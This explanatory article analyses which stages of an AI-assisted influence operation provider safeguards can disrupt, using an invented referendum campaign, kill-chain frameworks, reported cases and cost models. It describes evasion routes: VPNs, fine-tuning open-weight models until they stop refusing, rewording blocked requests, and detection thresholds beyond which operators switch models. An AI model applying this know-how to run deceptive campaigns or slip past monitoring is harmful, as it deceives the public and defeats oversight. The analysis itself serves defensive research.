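# Which stages of an influence operation AI model safeguards can disrupt

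## What is an influence operation, and what safeguards does an AI model have?

An influence operation is a coordinated, deceptive attempt to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. State services, hired firms, political parties and private groups all run such operations, some aimed at voters abroad and others at the operator's own country. Operators used to need people who could write large amounts of convincing text in the target's language under dozens of invented names. They now give part of this work to the same general-purpose AI models that the public uses. Providers, the companies that run these models, monitor accounts for signs of abuse and train the models to decline certain requests. How much these safeguards hinder an operation depends on which tasks the operator uses a provider's model for and what the provider can see of that use.

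### Where the line runs

*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) defines an influence operation as any "covert or deceptive" attempt to influence what a target audience thinks. The definition deliberately leaves out whether the message is true and who sends it. An operation can therefore consist entirely of accurate news items, provided that fake local journalists post them for a hidden sponsor. It also doesn't have to change anyone's mind, since some operations rouse people who already agree and others only draw attention away from an embarrassing story.

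The companies that police these operations use much the same test. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines influence operations by whether the actors conceal their identity or intentions. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior" and defines it mainly by the use of fake accounts. Its *Inauthentic behaviour* policy applies "agnostic of content or ideology". Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives the example of someone who creates a hundred accounts that seem to belong to ordinary citizens of a country and has them all push the same political view for a week.

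A residents' association that floods a town with one-sided leaflets under its own name is engaged in open advocacy. An advertiser says who is paying for an advert, but the same advert becomes part of an influence operation if the sponsor presents it as the view of an independent citizens' group. A person who passes on a wrong voting date because he believes it has made an honest mistake, even if an operator planted the date. The law seldom settles these cases. The *Report on FIMI Threats* (2026) from the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, describes foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI), its term for cross-border influence operations, as a "mostly non-illegal pattern of behaviour". Companies therefore do much of the policing under their own rules.

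Any such definition is difficult for an AI model to apply because the deception usually lies outside the text. A paragraph about lorry traffic reads the same whether a worried resident or a foreign consultancy wrote it, and the model that drafts it cannot see which account will post it.

### An invented operation, from plan to final report

Suppose a shipping company wants a coastal town to vote down a rival's container terminal in a local referendum, and wants to hide its interest in the result. It hires a consultancy abroad.

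The consultancy's staff first research who sits on the town council, which residents' groups have fought developers before and what people complain about on local forums. They use this to write a plan with a budget and two themes, traffic and fish stocks. One employee registers a web address for a fake local newspaper and invents an editor and two reporters. Another opens sixty social media accounts, gives each a face, a job and a few hobbies, and has them chat about football for a month so that they look like real people's accounts. These invented identities are the operation's personas.

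Writers then produce a few original articles, but they take most from the real regional paper and rework them to include a gloomy paragraph about the terminal. Each article gets a dozen comments and a cartoon, and a translator puts it all into the language of the town's largest minority. A programmer writes a script to spread the posts over the day. The accounts post links in neighbourhood groups and praise one another's posts, and the consultancy buys some advertisements. Real residents reply, a few of them angrily, and somebody has to answer in character and stay consistent with each persona's details, such as one persona's job as a nurse.

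On Fridays a manager counts the views, ranks the writers and drafts a note to the client that presents the figures favorably. In the fifth week the platform, meaning the social network that carries the posts, deletes forty of the accounts. The consultancy works out how the platform detected them, buys replacements and continues. After the vote, it sends the client a final report and an invoice.

These jobs fall into seven stages, sorted by purpose: planning and research; accounts and personas; content production; placement and reach; interaction with the audience; management and reporting; and recovery after a takedown. Writing propaganda, the job that most people associate with AI, belongs to only one stage. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) lists a much wider range of tasks that operators have tried with models, including writing short comments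 and long articles, creating names and biographies for accounts, researching public sources, translating, proofreading and fixing simple code. Many of these requests would look ordinary coming from a student or a small business. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that operators may use different models at different points in their work, so one provider may not receive all of their requests.

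### The safeguards on a hosted model

Goldstein and colleagues name four things an operator needs to use a language model for an influence operation: a capable model, access to it, a way to distribute its output, and an audience that absorbs the message. A provider has the most leverage over access. When a model is hosted, meaning it runs on the provider's own servers, every request and answer passes through the provider's systems, so the provider can set conditions at several points.

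The conditions begin as written rules. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, commits the company to not allowing their use for targeted or scaled manipulation, and its *Usage policies* (2026) forbid deceit, impersonation and election interference. Anthropic's more detailed *Usage Policy* bars users from operating fake personas or media outlets to mislead people about where a message comes from, hiding who sponsors it, or spreading it through outlets that only appear to be independent. Users may not plant such material for search engines and AI systems to pick up as corroboration. The policy also bans building tools for a deceptive campaign and selling such a campaign as a service, so the invented consultancy would break the rules before publishing anything.

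The two companies treat open campaigning differently. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* allows a campaign to use the company's models for an internal memo or a speech that a person will deliver, but not to produce posts, emails or advertisements at scale, even if a human checks each one before it goes out. Anthropic forbids deceptive campaigns, but the company's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) counts creating campaign content among the legitimate requests that a model should fulfil. OpenAI's broader rule lets its staff act against mass-produced campaign messages without first establishing deception, but it also prevents honest campaigners from using the models to produce messages at scale.

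Rules need enforcement to stop people who are willing to break them, and the crudest method is to refuse service to whole countries. OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, and the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reports that companies from countries including China, Russia, North Korea and Iran cannot use Anthropic's commercial services. Companies from these countries kept gaining access through subsidiaries registered elsewhere, so Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to any organisation more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in an excluded region. Individuals can evade the restrictions more easily by using a virtual private network (VPN), which routes a connection through another country, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have found operators doing this. A location check shows the provider where a user appears to be but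 not what the user intends to do, so a consultancy in a permitted country can pass without disguising its location.

Once a user has access, the first obstacle is the model itself, which may refuse all or part of a request. Providers train models to do this. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), policy staff work with the teams that fine-tune the model (adjust its behaviour through further training) so that it learns to distinguish attempts to create fraudulent content or plan harm from ordinary discussion of a sensitive subject. The model can assess a request only from the conversation. If the consultancy asks for sixty fake residents who oppose a terminal, the purpose is clear from the request, but if it asks for a translation of an article on fish stocks, the model has no reason to refuse.

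In early 2026, Anthropic tested how its models respond to 600 single requests about elections. Half were harmful and half were legitimate, because refusing honest users is also a failure. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to 100% of the requests and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. In a second test, which used simulated multi-turn conversations that imitated the step-by-step tactics of an influence operation, they scored 94% and 90%. The lower scores show that near-perfect results on single requests are a poor guide to how a model handles a patient operator. They do not prove that spreading a task over many messages weakens refusals, because the two tests used different material.

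Classifiers add a second check. They are separate models that read conversations as they happen, each tuned to detect one kind of violation. When a classifier flags a request, Anthropic can add instructions that steer the main model's answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer altogether. An operator who has persuaded the main model to comply must therefore still get past the classifiers. But the classifiers have to process trillions of tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write, without slowing the service or interrupting harmless conversations, and that limits how strict a provider can make them. Like refusals, they also struggle to catch conduct that is harmful only in bulk. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues explain in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* that this is because such a classifier reduces each interaction to a score. For example, a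 user who asks a model to click a button on a website may be testing the site or running a click farm that defrauds advertisers. Similarly, a single comment about lorry traffic may be harmless or part of an influence operation, but six hundred comments in sixty voices are strong evidence of an operation.

In account monitoring, the provider reviews a user's activity across many requests and sometimes compares several accounts. In the method that Sumers and colleagues describe, one model condenses each interaction into a few hundred tokens that record what the user wanted and what happened. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern, with references to typical interactions so that a human reviewer can check the originals. Reviewers judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough for deciding whether there was harm,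 and 98% complete enough, but these figures do not measure how many abusers the method catches. Anthropic built the method to supervise a feature that lets its model operate a computer, and has since listed automated influence operations among the abuses it helps to expose. The company's investigators also compare their findings with outside reporting. If they confirm a violation, Anthropic's rules allow it to warn the user, slow or suspend the service, or close the account.

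Refusals and monitoring differ in timing as well as in breadth. A refusal comes before the model writes the text, while monitoring leads to a ban only after the operator has made enough requests to form a pattern. By then the operator may have taken away a lot of finished work, but still loses the account and anything set up in it.

A provider can mark the images its models generate so that people can later check where they came from. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes two such marks. C2PA metadata travels with the image file and carries a cryptographic signature and details of the image's origin. SynthID, an invisible watermark in the image itself, holds less information but can survive a screenshot. OpenAI is previewing a public website where anyone can check an image for either mark. The marks help a platform or a suspicious reader who checks an image,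 but they don't stop an operator from making or posting it. A missing mark proves little, because the image may come from another company's model. The marks also don't cover text, which is most of what the consultancy produces. For images that depict election interference or might discourage voting, OpenAI also has its models draw cartoons instead of photorealistic scenes, which makes the result harder to pass off as evidence.

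The last safeguard is information sharing, which helps because AI providers and platforms see different parts of an operation. Anthropic may notice an operation while the operator is still choosing targets and drafting material, before a social network has anything to examine, but it says its own visibility into an operation "ends once it's live". OpenAI likewise does not always know how people distribute what its models write. Platforms can see the posts, the accounts and the audience's reaction, but have no record of the planning. Providers therefore pass indicators, such as web addresses, account names and the servers behind a set of sites, to platforms and other AI companies, and follow up leads from them. Meta also shares its findings with industry peers and security researchers.

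OpenAI has regularly published reports on its investigations since February 2024, and Anthropic now does so too, with reports in March, August and November 2025 and in September 2026. These reports are a main source of evidence on how operators use hosted models, but they give a skewed picture, because Anthropic says it selects the most notable and novel cases over typical ones, and no company can report an operator it failed to notice.

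### Open-weight models

Nearly all of these safeguards depend on the provider being between the user and the model. An open-weight model can be used without a provider. Its maker publishes the weights (the numbers, produced by training, that determine how the model behaves), and anyone with suitable hardware can download them and run the model privately. An operator who does this keeps his requests on his own machines, so the maker can't close his account, summarise his traffic or run a classifier on it, and can set usage rules only through the licence.

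A downloaded model still refuses some requests because training built refusals into its weights, but these refusals offer little protection. An operator with some technical skill can fine-tune the model until it stops refusing, or use a version that somebody else has already altered this way. He can also reword a request a hundred times without anyone seeing the failed attempts. Protection depends mainly on who controls the machine. If the consultancy rents an open-weight model from a hosting company, that company could monitor its use much as OpenAI or Anthropic would, provided it made the effort.

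Operators could avoid safeguards by using unrestricted models before most of those safeguards existed. Goldstein and colleagues noted in January 2023 that models only slightly less capable than OpenAI's language model GPT-3 were already public with no restrictions on use. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) described a covert campaign that appeared to rely partly on locally deployed models. OpenAI saw signs of this only because someone involved in the campaign also used ChatGPT.

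## How can an operation be divided into stages?

Most ways of dividing an influence operation into stages come from the "kill chain", an idea computer security borrowed from the military. US targeting doctrine breaks an attack into six steps: find a target, fix its location, track it, choose a weapon, engage it and assess the effect. The military calls this a chain because a failure at any step interrupts the whole attack. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011) applied the same reasoning to hackers targeting the defence manufacturer Lockheed Martin.

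The cyber kill chain divides an intrusion into seven phases. The intruder researches a target (reconnaissance), packs malicious code into a file such as a PDF (weaponization) and emails it to an employee (delivery). When the employee opens the file, the code runs (exploitation) and installs a back door (installation). The back door contacts a server that the intruder controls (command and control), and the intruder can then start stealing files (actions on objectives). Each phase depends on the one before it, so a filter that stops the email protects the files even if every later defence would have failed.

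Hutchins and colleagues also argue that defenders can use what they learn from one attack to stop the next, because persistent intruders reuse tools and servers that would cost too much to rebuild each time. In one illustration, defenders block an attack in December and discover that it contained a previously unknown exploit. The intruders return in March with new packaging and a new delivery route, which get past the old defences, but they use the same exploit and the defenders are ready for it. By June the defenders have countermeasures at every phase from weaponization to command and control, so the intruders would have to change all of those phases at once to escape them.

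These two advantages rest on different assumptions. A single countermeasure can stop an intrusion because the intruder needs every phase, whereas defenders can learn from past attempts as long as the attacker reuses something. Influence operators reuse a lot, but they don't need every stage.

### The ten-link chain

Eric Hutchins later moved to Meta and adapted the idea with Ben Nimmo, an investigator of influence operations. Nimmo and Hutchins (2023), in *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, describe a chain of ten links that is meant to fit scams, spying and human trafficking as well as influence operations:

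1. Acquiring assets: obtaining anything the operation will control, from email addresses and social media accounts to office space.
2. Disguising assets: making them look authentic, for instance with a stolen profile picture or a fake journalist who has a matching history on several sites.
3. Gathering information: looking up targets, copying data from public pages or following trending topics.
4. Coordinating and planning: training recruits, handing out targets and hashtags, or automating posts across many accounts.
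5. Testing platform defences: posting variations of a forbidden text or image to see which ones the platform catches.
6. Evading detection: repeated tricks to get past those defences, such as writing "vaxcin" for the French "vaccin".
7. Indiscriminate engagement: publishing without any visible effort to reach a particular audience, which the two call "post and pray".
8. Targeted engagement: putting material in front of chosen people through advertisements, hashtags, replies or emails to journalists.
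9. Compromising assets: breaking into or taking over other people's accounts and information.
10. Enabling longevity: surviving exposure or a takedown, for instance by giving a deleted persona a new account.

Most kill chains are shorter because they begin with reconnaissance. Nimmo and Hutchins argue that by the time an operator researches targets on social media, they have usually obtained an internet connection, an email address and an account, and have probably disguised them. Nimmo and Hutchins also restrict their chain to behaviour that investigators can observe or establish with high confidence, so it excludes an operation's strategic goal.

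Their summary makes a weaker claim than the intrusion version, that a defender who breaks one link can disrupt "at least part of the operation" and one who breaks many can disrupt it comprehensively. Later they write that disrupting one tactic can disrupt an entire operation, which is closer to the original claim and harder to defend. The practical use they describe doesn't depend on either claim. For example, an operation might register its accounts through an obscure email provider, give them computer-generated faces and then spam links to state media. Investigators who look for that provider and those faces together may find the next batch of accounts before it posts anything.

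### DISARM

DISARM, short for Disinformation Analysis and Risk Management, is a much larger catalogue of what operators do. It began under another name, AMITT, in 2019, and the DISARM Foundation's *DISARM Framework* counts the European Union, the United Nations and NATO among the institutions that have used it. Its model is MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of hackers' techniques. Version 1.6.1 contains 391 techniques, according to Debunk.org's *Disinformation Analysis and Risk Management (DISARM)*, a guide from a Lithuanian group that investigates disinformation. DISARM groups the techniques under 16 tactics, and the DISARM Foundation's *DISARM Tactics* assigns each tactic to one of four phases:

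- Plan, in which the operator settles on an outcome and a way to reach it: Plan Strategy, Plan Objectives, Target Audience Analysis.
- Prepare, in which the operator assembles people, channels and content: Develop Narratives, Develop Content, Establish Assets, Establish Legitimacy, Microtarget, Select Channels and Affordances (an affordance is something a platform allows its users to do).
- Execute, which runs from first exposure to wrap-up: Conduct Pump Priming (a small trial release), Deliver Content, Maximise Exposure, Drive Online Harms (such as harassment), Drive Offline Activity (such as rallies), Persist in the Information Environment.
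- Assess, in which the operator looks at how well it worked: Assess Effectiveness.

Every technique has a code, so analysts working in different languages can count the same behaviour across many cases. Debunk.org coded a network of pro-Kremlin accounts on X and, separately, a fake journalist who lured Lithuanian presidential candidates into interviews that were dubbed and posted on YouTube. The two cases looked very different but shared two codes, one for distorting facts and one for dividing audiences by geography. A code records only that an operator used a technique, not how many people saw the result or whether it changed their minds.

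The DISARM Foundation's *DISARM Disinformation TTP (Tactics, Techniques and Procedures) Framework* explains that its developers created its phases "so we could check we didn't miss anything". Such a checklist can be complete without implying that an operator must finish one phase before starting another, or must stop if one is disrupted.

### Where Goldstein and colleagues would intervene

Goldstein and colleagues divide an operation that uses machine-written text into four stages, based on where a defender could intervene. The stages run from building the model to the text's effect on the reader, and they assign different countermeasures to each.

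At model design and construction, developers could build models whose output is easier to detect, and governments could control access to AI hardware. At model access, providers could tighten their usage restrictions and improve their security, since operators can steal models as well as build them or use them openly. At content dissemination, platforms and providers could work together to identify AI text, or platforms could require proof that a real person runs each account. At belief formation, institutions could teach media literacy, and developers could offer AI tools that help readers find reliable information. The paper also proposes criteria for judging each measure, such as feasibility and side effects.

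Much of this process happens outside the operator's own work. Somebody else usually builds the model, often years earlier, and beliefs form in the audience. Goldstein and colleagues call their scheme a simplified kill chain for language models, and add that influence operations "do not need AI models in order to succeed". Cutting an operator off from every model would break their chain at the access stage, but he could still run an operation with human writers.

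### The divisions side by side

Set against the seven stages from planning to recovery, the three schemes line up roughly as follows.

| Stage | Links in Nimmo and Hutchins | Tactics in DISARM | Stages in Goldstein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and research | Gathering information; coordinating and planning; testing platform defences | Plan Strategy; Plan Objectives; Target Audience Analysis; Select Channels and Affordances | None |
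| Accounts and personas | Acquiring assets; disguising assets; compromising assets | Establish Assets; Establish Legitimacy | Content dissemination, through proof of personhood |
| Content production | None | Develop Narratives; Develop Content | Model design and construction; model access |
| Placement and reach | Indiscriminate engagement; targeted engagement; evading detection | Microtarget; Conduct Pump Priming; Deliver Content; Maximise Exposure | Content dissemination |
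| Interaction with the audience | Targeted engagement | Drive Online Harms; Drive Offline Activity | Content dissemination, in part |
| Management and reporting | Coordinating and planning | Assess Effectiveness | None |
| Recovery after a takedown | Enabling longevity | Persist in the Information Environment | None |
| Outside the seven stages | None | None | Belief formation |

Some of these placements are debatable. Evading detection, for example, goes on throughout an operation, and DISARM includes avoiding a takedown under Persist in the Information Environment. Other links are split between stages because the seven stages separate tasks that need different help from a model. Nimmo and Hutchins count both an advertisement and a personal reply as targeted engagement. Buying an advertisement mostly takes money and an account the platform accepts, but answering an angry resident in character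 takes a person or a model that can keep up a conversation. Similarly, a weekly report to the client involves coordination but reaches no audience, and it may reveal more about the operation's purpose than anything the public sees.

The largest gap in the table is in content production. The ten-link chain has no link for it, although this is the job most associated with language models. In their worked examples, Nimmo and Hutchins file writing under other links. For PeaceData, a fake news site that Russia's Internet Research Agency ran in 2020, they put copying articles from real sites under gathering information, recruiting unwitting native-language authors under evading detection, and giving some articles a political slant under targeted engagement.

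The chain has no link for drafting content. This is understandable because it was built from the cases of a social media company, whose investigators see a post when it appears and seldom learn who drafted it. The chain also covers spying and trafficking, which require little writing for publication. It mentions AI only as a source of fake faces for disguising accounts. But drafting may be the part of an operation that a model provider sees best, and a provider that adopted the ten links unchanged would have no obvious place to record a request for two hundred comments.

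DISARM defines its Develop Content tactic as creating or acquiring text, images and other material. Under that tactic, the DISARM Foundation's *Technique T0085.001* gives AI-generated text its own entry. Including acquired material matters because an operator who can't get a model to write an article can copy one. Analysts can use DISARM alongside the ten-link chain, and the DISARM Foundation revised its catalogue in November 2024 partly to make the two work better together.

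Computer security filled a similar gap in March 2026, when MITRE added an entry for written content, *Generate Content* (2026), to its ATT&CK catalogue. The entry covers phishing messages, posts for social media personas and the stories that keep a persona believable, whether a person or an AI tool writes them. MITRE cautions that defenders can't easily prevent this work because much of it happens out of their sight. A company that receives a forged email can't see it being written, but if a hosted model helped to write it, the model's provider had the request on its own servers.

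### When operators skip a link

Nimmo and Hutchins describe their links as modular, meaning that "not every operator goes through every phase". They apply the chain to three operations in detail. The only one with an entry under all ten links is the Russian military intelligence operation that hacked and leaked emails from Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign. For PeaceData, they found no evidence of indiscriminate engagement or compromised accounts, and they list no testing of platform defences. V_V, an anti-vaccine movement that harassed people in France and Italy, has no entry for testing defences or gathering information.

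A missing entry doesn't prove that the operator skipped the step. V_V's members, for example, must have found out somehow whom to harass. The account of the Clinton operation draws on US Justice Department documents that describe server rentals and financial transactions, while the other two cases rely on evidence that outside researchers can usually get. Still, PeaceData recruited real freelance journalists and shared links in sympathetic Facebook groups. As far as anyone can tell, it hacked no accounts, so a perfect defence against hacking would not have slowed it down.

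The security expert Bruce Schneier drew the same conclusion from a different list in *Influence Operations Kill Chain* (2019). His eight steps are more strategic, beginning with finding the cracks in a society and ending with playing the long game. He observes that disrupting any one step is enough to stop a cyberattack but not an influence operation, because its operators can skip some steps, carry out several at once or take them out of order.

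The difference comes from how much the steps depend on one another. A back door can't contact its server until the intruder has installed it. The consultancy hired to stop the container terminal has far more freedom. It could skip its research and repeat the town's common complaint about lorries. It could also ignore every reply and send the client nothing until the vote. It does need an identity to publish under and something to publish, but it can buy old accounts if it can't invent convincing new ones, and it can copy articles from the regional paper if it can't get a model to write them. A safeguard stops an operation outright only if it blocks a task that the operator needs and can't do any other way.

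An operator may start again after an operation ends. The last steps of one operation then run into the first steps of the next, which Nimmo and Hutchins call the daisy-chain effect, and any line between the two is largely arbitrary. For practical purposes, they treat an operation as new when it has changed most of its procedures for acquiring and disguising assets, so a harassment network that returns on the same internet addresses with the same branding is still the same operation. The operation that people linked to the Internet Research Agency set up in Ghana in early 2020 counted as new because it had new offices and accounts and used a local non-governmental organisation as cover.

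The argument that defenders can exploit an operator's repeated habits holds up better than the argument that breaking one stage stops the whole operation. Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese operation, lost one of its Twitter personas and came back on other accounts with the same name and picture, posting "This is my new account". The takedown didn't stop the operation, but the reused details made the replacements easy to recognise. To avoid that, the operator would have had to build a new persona from nothing, which takes time even if no single obstacle would stop the operation.

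### The "Data Center Bandwagon" accounts

A case from June 2026 is detailed enough to illustrate most of the seven stages. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts that the company banned and named the "Data Center Bandwagon" campaign. OpenAI believes the users probably belonged to a social media team at a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial government clients. They wrote requests in Simplified Chinese, asked for answers in English and Chinese, and used VPNs because OpenAI doesn't offer its models in China.

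The team produced short comments and pictures for Americans that blamed data centres and AI for rising household electricity bills. For example, it used reporting from a real regional newspaper to request comic strips about a grid operator's capacity auctions, in which the operator pays power plants to be available when demand peaks. The team also targeted Chinese people living abroad with attacks on critics of the Chinese government, above all Li Ying, a dissident known online as "Teacher Li".

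| Stage | Work the team took to ChatGPT | What the model refused | What happened elsewhere, or is unreported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and research | Public information about Li | No refusal reported | How the team carried out its analysis of Facebook |
| Accounts and personas | Text in the voices of invented Americans and Chinese immigrants; code to automate logins | No refusal reported | Control of the accounts on X |
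| Content production | Comments, comic strips and edited images | Inflammatory or personal attacks on Li | The newspaper reporting behind the comic strips |
| Placement and reach | No direct role reported | No refusal reported | Posting on X with hashtags and links to real news |
| Interaction with the audience | Messages to a YouTuber; code to manage interactions on several platforms | No refusal reported | Whether anyone sent the messages |
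| Management and reporting | Work reports; lists of usernames sorted for worksheets | No refusal reported | Any delivery of the reports to clients |
| Recovery after a takedown | A report that recommended backup accounts | No refusal reported | Whether the team used the backups |

The personas were ordinary people: students, mothers, clerks, workers and investors. In what OpenAI regards as a new tactic, some were to pose as Chinese immigrants in the United States and encourage a former Chinese police officer living there to talk about the country's "dark side". The team asked ChatGPT to write messages to a YouTuber for this purpose. A request like this belongs to the audience interaction stage, but it relies on biographies invented in the persona stage, and the resulting content would have been delivered by somebody else.

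Much of the other work was clerical. ChatGPT pulled usernames out of text, put X or YouTube addresses in front of them, removed hyperlinks and arranged the results for a worksheet. A spreadsheet can do all of this. For a team with many accounts, the code for automating logins was more useful, though a programmer could have written it without a model.

The work reports, which the team asked ChatGPT to generate, polish and edit, were the most revealing part. One dealt entirely with Facebook. It advised building believable personas from posts about daily life and having the accounts interact so that their support would look spontaneous. It also proposed combining ordinary posts with paid advertisements, testing which topics and formats worked, keeping backup accounts, and separating the handling of different accounts so that Facebook wouldn't notice the coordination. Such a plan is harder to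 explain innocently than a comic strip about electricity prices, which could come from any annoyed customer.

OpenAI reports one refusal in this campaign. When the team asked for comments insulting Li, the model declined to write inflammatory or personal attacks. On a strict reading of the kill chain, that refusal should have disrupted the operation. The team didn't get the insults from the model, but the comments and pictures about electricity went ahead, and so did the clerical work. OpenAI doesn't report whether the team wrote the insults by hand or gave up on them. Insults take little skill to write, so the refusal probably hurt the team less than losing the comic strips or the login code would have.

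The ban affected more of the operation because the team had used the same service for help with personas, writing, programming and reporting. The ban couldn't remove the accounts on X, which the team and the platform controlled, and the team could still use any text or code it had already saved.

OpenAI found no evidence that the campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own activity, but it doesn't credit its safeguards with that result, and the posts had already gone up. The company also has a stake in the subject, since its business depends on new data centres. Its account of who was behind the campaign is based partly on prompts and uploaded files that outsiders can't examine.

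## What would count as disrupting a stage?

AI providers usually say they have disrupted an operation when they have banned its accounts. But a safeguard can have four different outcomes: the model refuses a request, the operator loses time on a task, the operator pays more to complete it, and some of the intended audience never sees the material. A refusal can happen without any of the other three.

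### A refusal that didn't stop the campaign

In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user whom OpenAI links to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. The plan's six parts included sending Japanese politicians complaints from invented foreign residents and stirring up anger about American tariffs. The model refused to advise on it, as Bloomberg Government reported in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). At the end of the month, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on the campaign. The campaign had gone ahead with five of the six parts, apparently without OpenAI's models.

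The refusal may have delayed the campaign, but the two requests were only about two weeks apart, and the team may have lost none of that time. The refusal's effect on the campaign's cost is also unclear. The campaign did fail to find an audience. OpenAI found YouTube videos with no more than four views, and the most popular meme on the art site Pixiv had 108. But according to the user, platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days, which probably explains the small audience better than the refusal does.

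An operation can also fail to reach its audience even if the model never refuses a request. For example, a social network can delete a persona, which keeps readers from seeing the posts the model wrote for it.

### What a safeguard adds to the bill

Friction is the extra money, time, skill or risk of exposure that a safeguard imposes on an operator. Money is the easiest part to model. An operator whose request fails can retry, by rewording it or opening a new account, or can substitute another model, a human writer or copied text. A sensible operator chooses whichever is cheaper:

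added cost per item = share of requests blocked × the smaller of (cost of retrying, extra cost of the best substitute)

Suppose the consultancy that opposes the container terminal wants comments from a hosted model that blocks 40% of its requests. For each blocked request, it can spend 5 cents of staff time rewording the request until the model complies, or use an open-weight model that costs 2 cents more than the hosted one. These numbers are invented. The consultancy chooses the open-weight model, so the safeguard adds an average of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 cents per comment. Making rewording ten times harder wouldn't change that figure, because the consultancy wasn't rewording anyway.

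Without the open-weight model, the best substitute might be a writer who costs 30 cents more per comment. The consultancy would then reword its blocked requests, at an added cost of 0.4 × 5 = 2 cents per comment. The provider could raise that added cost by making rewording harder, but only to 0.4 × 30 = 12 cents, because at that point the consultancy would hire the writer. The cost of retrying has to include every failed attempt. If a model refuses 80% of attempts at random, a blocked request needs five more attempts on average.

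Raising the cost of one stage raises the cost of the whole operation only in proportion to that stage's share of the budget. If a stage takes a share w of the budget and its cost is multiplied by k, the total rises by a fraction w(k − 1). Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the consultancy spends $15,000 of a $100,000 budget on content, and a safeguard doubles that cost. The total rises by 15%, to $115,000. If accounts took half the budget, a 30% increase in their cost would have the same effect.

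If the consultancy doesn't have another $15,000, it could shrink the whole operation by about 13%, or keep everything else the same and publish half as much. It might also decide that some comments aren't worth the higher price. Friction reduces the amount of material only if the consultancy cuts back in one of these ways. The formulas leave out time and the risk of exposure. A two-week delay hardly matters to a state service that plans to continue for years, but it could ruin a campaign if the referendum is ten days away.

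### Musser's cost analysis

*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) examines this trade-off in much more detail for short social media posts. It compares staff who write every post themselves with staff who review a model's drafts. Musser, a researcher at Georgetown University, also co-wrote the report by Goldstein and colleagues.

| Variable | Meaning | Values Musser used |
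|---|---|---|
| W | Hourly wage | $1.41 to $9.53 |
| L | Posts a person writes by hand in an hour | 5 to 25 |
| α | How many times faster a person can obtain and review a draft than write a post | 2 to 10 |
| p | Share of drafts that are usable, perhaps after a light edit | 0 to 1 |
| IC | Computing cost of one draft | $0.0006 to $0.024 |
| P | Cost of getting back in after the provider detects the operator | Half an hour's to two hours' wages |
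| λ | Chance of detection for each draft | Varied to find what would deter the operator |

The wage and output figures came from job advertisements and news reports about Russian operations between 2014 and 2022, and the review speeds came from studies of programmers using AI to complete code. Because all these figures are uncertain, Musser ran the calculation with 10,000 random combinations of them.

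A post written by hand costs W/L, or 44 cents on average. With a model, the operator pays for computing and review on every draft, including those staff reject, so a usable post costs (W/(αL) + IC)/p. Computing costs so little compared with labour that the model saves money roughly when α is greater than 1/p. For example, if staff can review drafts four times as fast as they can write posts (α = 4), slightly more than one draft in four has to be usable (p > 0.25).

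Across the random combinations, the model broke even when about 25% of its drafts were usable, with a 95% range of 12% to 51%. At 75% usable, it cut content costs by about two thirds and saved an average of $3 million over ten million posts, with a range of $430,000 to $9.4 million. A highly reliable model could save up to 70%. These savings apply only to content, and Musser warns that maintaining fake accounts may cost more than writing. If content is 15% of the budget, a 70% saving cuts the operation's total cost by only 10.5%.

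Musser then added monitoring. Each time the provider detects the operator, the operator pays a penalty P and starts again, so monitoring adds Pλ to the cost of a draft, where λ is the chance of detection per draft. The average penalty was $6.84, so a 0.1% chance of detection adds less than a cent per draft, while a 4% chance adds 27 cents. If the only alternative is writing by hand, the provider needs a detection rate of about 4%, or one detection every 25 drafts on average, to make an operator give up a model that produces usable drafts 75% of the time. A higher detection rate adds no further cost, because the operator has already gone back to human writers.

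An open-weight model lowers this ceiling sharply. Let p₁ be the usable share for the hosted model and p₂ the share for the open-weight one. The operator stays with the hosted model only while

Pλ < (W/(αL) + IC) × (p₁ − p₂)/p₂

The right-hand side is the cost of a draft multiplied by the hosted model's advantage in reliability. If the open-weight model is 90% as reliable, and both produce usable drafts more than half the time, the operator switches once the detection rate reaches about 0.2%. Monitoring can then add at most $250,000 over ten million posts, or 2.5 cents a post. If human writers are the only fallback, the maximum ranges from under $1 million to about $3.5 million, depending on the hosted model's reliability. Musser also gives an average of $740,000 for two models with usable shares of 75% and 70%, but this doesn't fit the formula, which gives just under $100,000 at the average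 values.

Setting up an open-weight model also costs money. In one of Musser's scenarios, an operator spends $600 fine-tuning one to match a hosted model with a 0.1% detection rate. This pays off after roughly 130,000 posts, so monitoring has more effect on small operations. Training a new model for $4.6 million would pay off only after about 410 million posts.

### Which of Musser's assumptions have aged

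The assumption that a person reviews every draft is now the most outdated. Anthropic found a network linked to an Iranian opposition group, the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, that gave a shared AI agent long-term files of banned words, approved sources and rules for managing accounts. The agent could keep producing content without a person directing each session, although a committee still approved material. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025) also found that campaigns using AI had produced content faster and at a larger scale. If nobody has to review the drafts, a post costs little more than the computing, about a cent in Musser's model. Going back to human writers would then cost the operator much more than it would if people reviewed every draft, but switching to another model would cost little.

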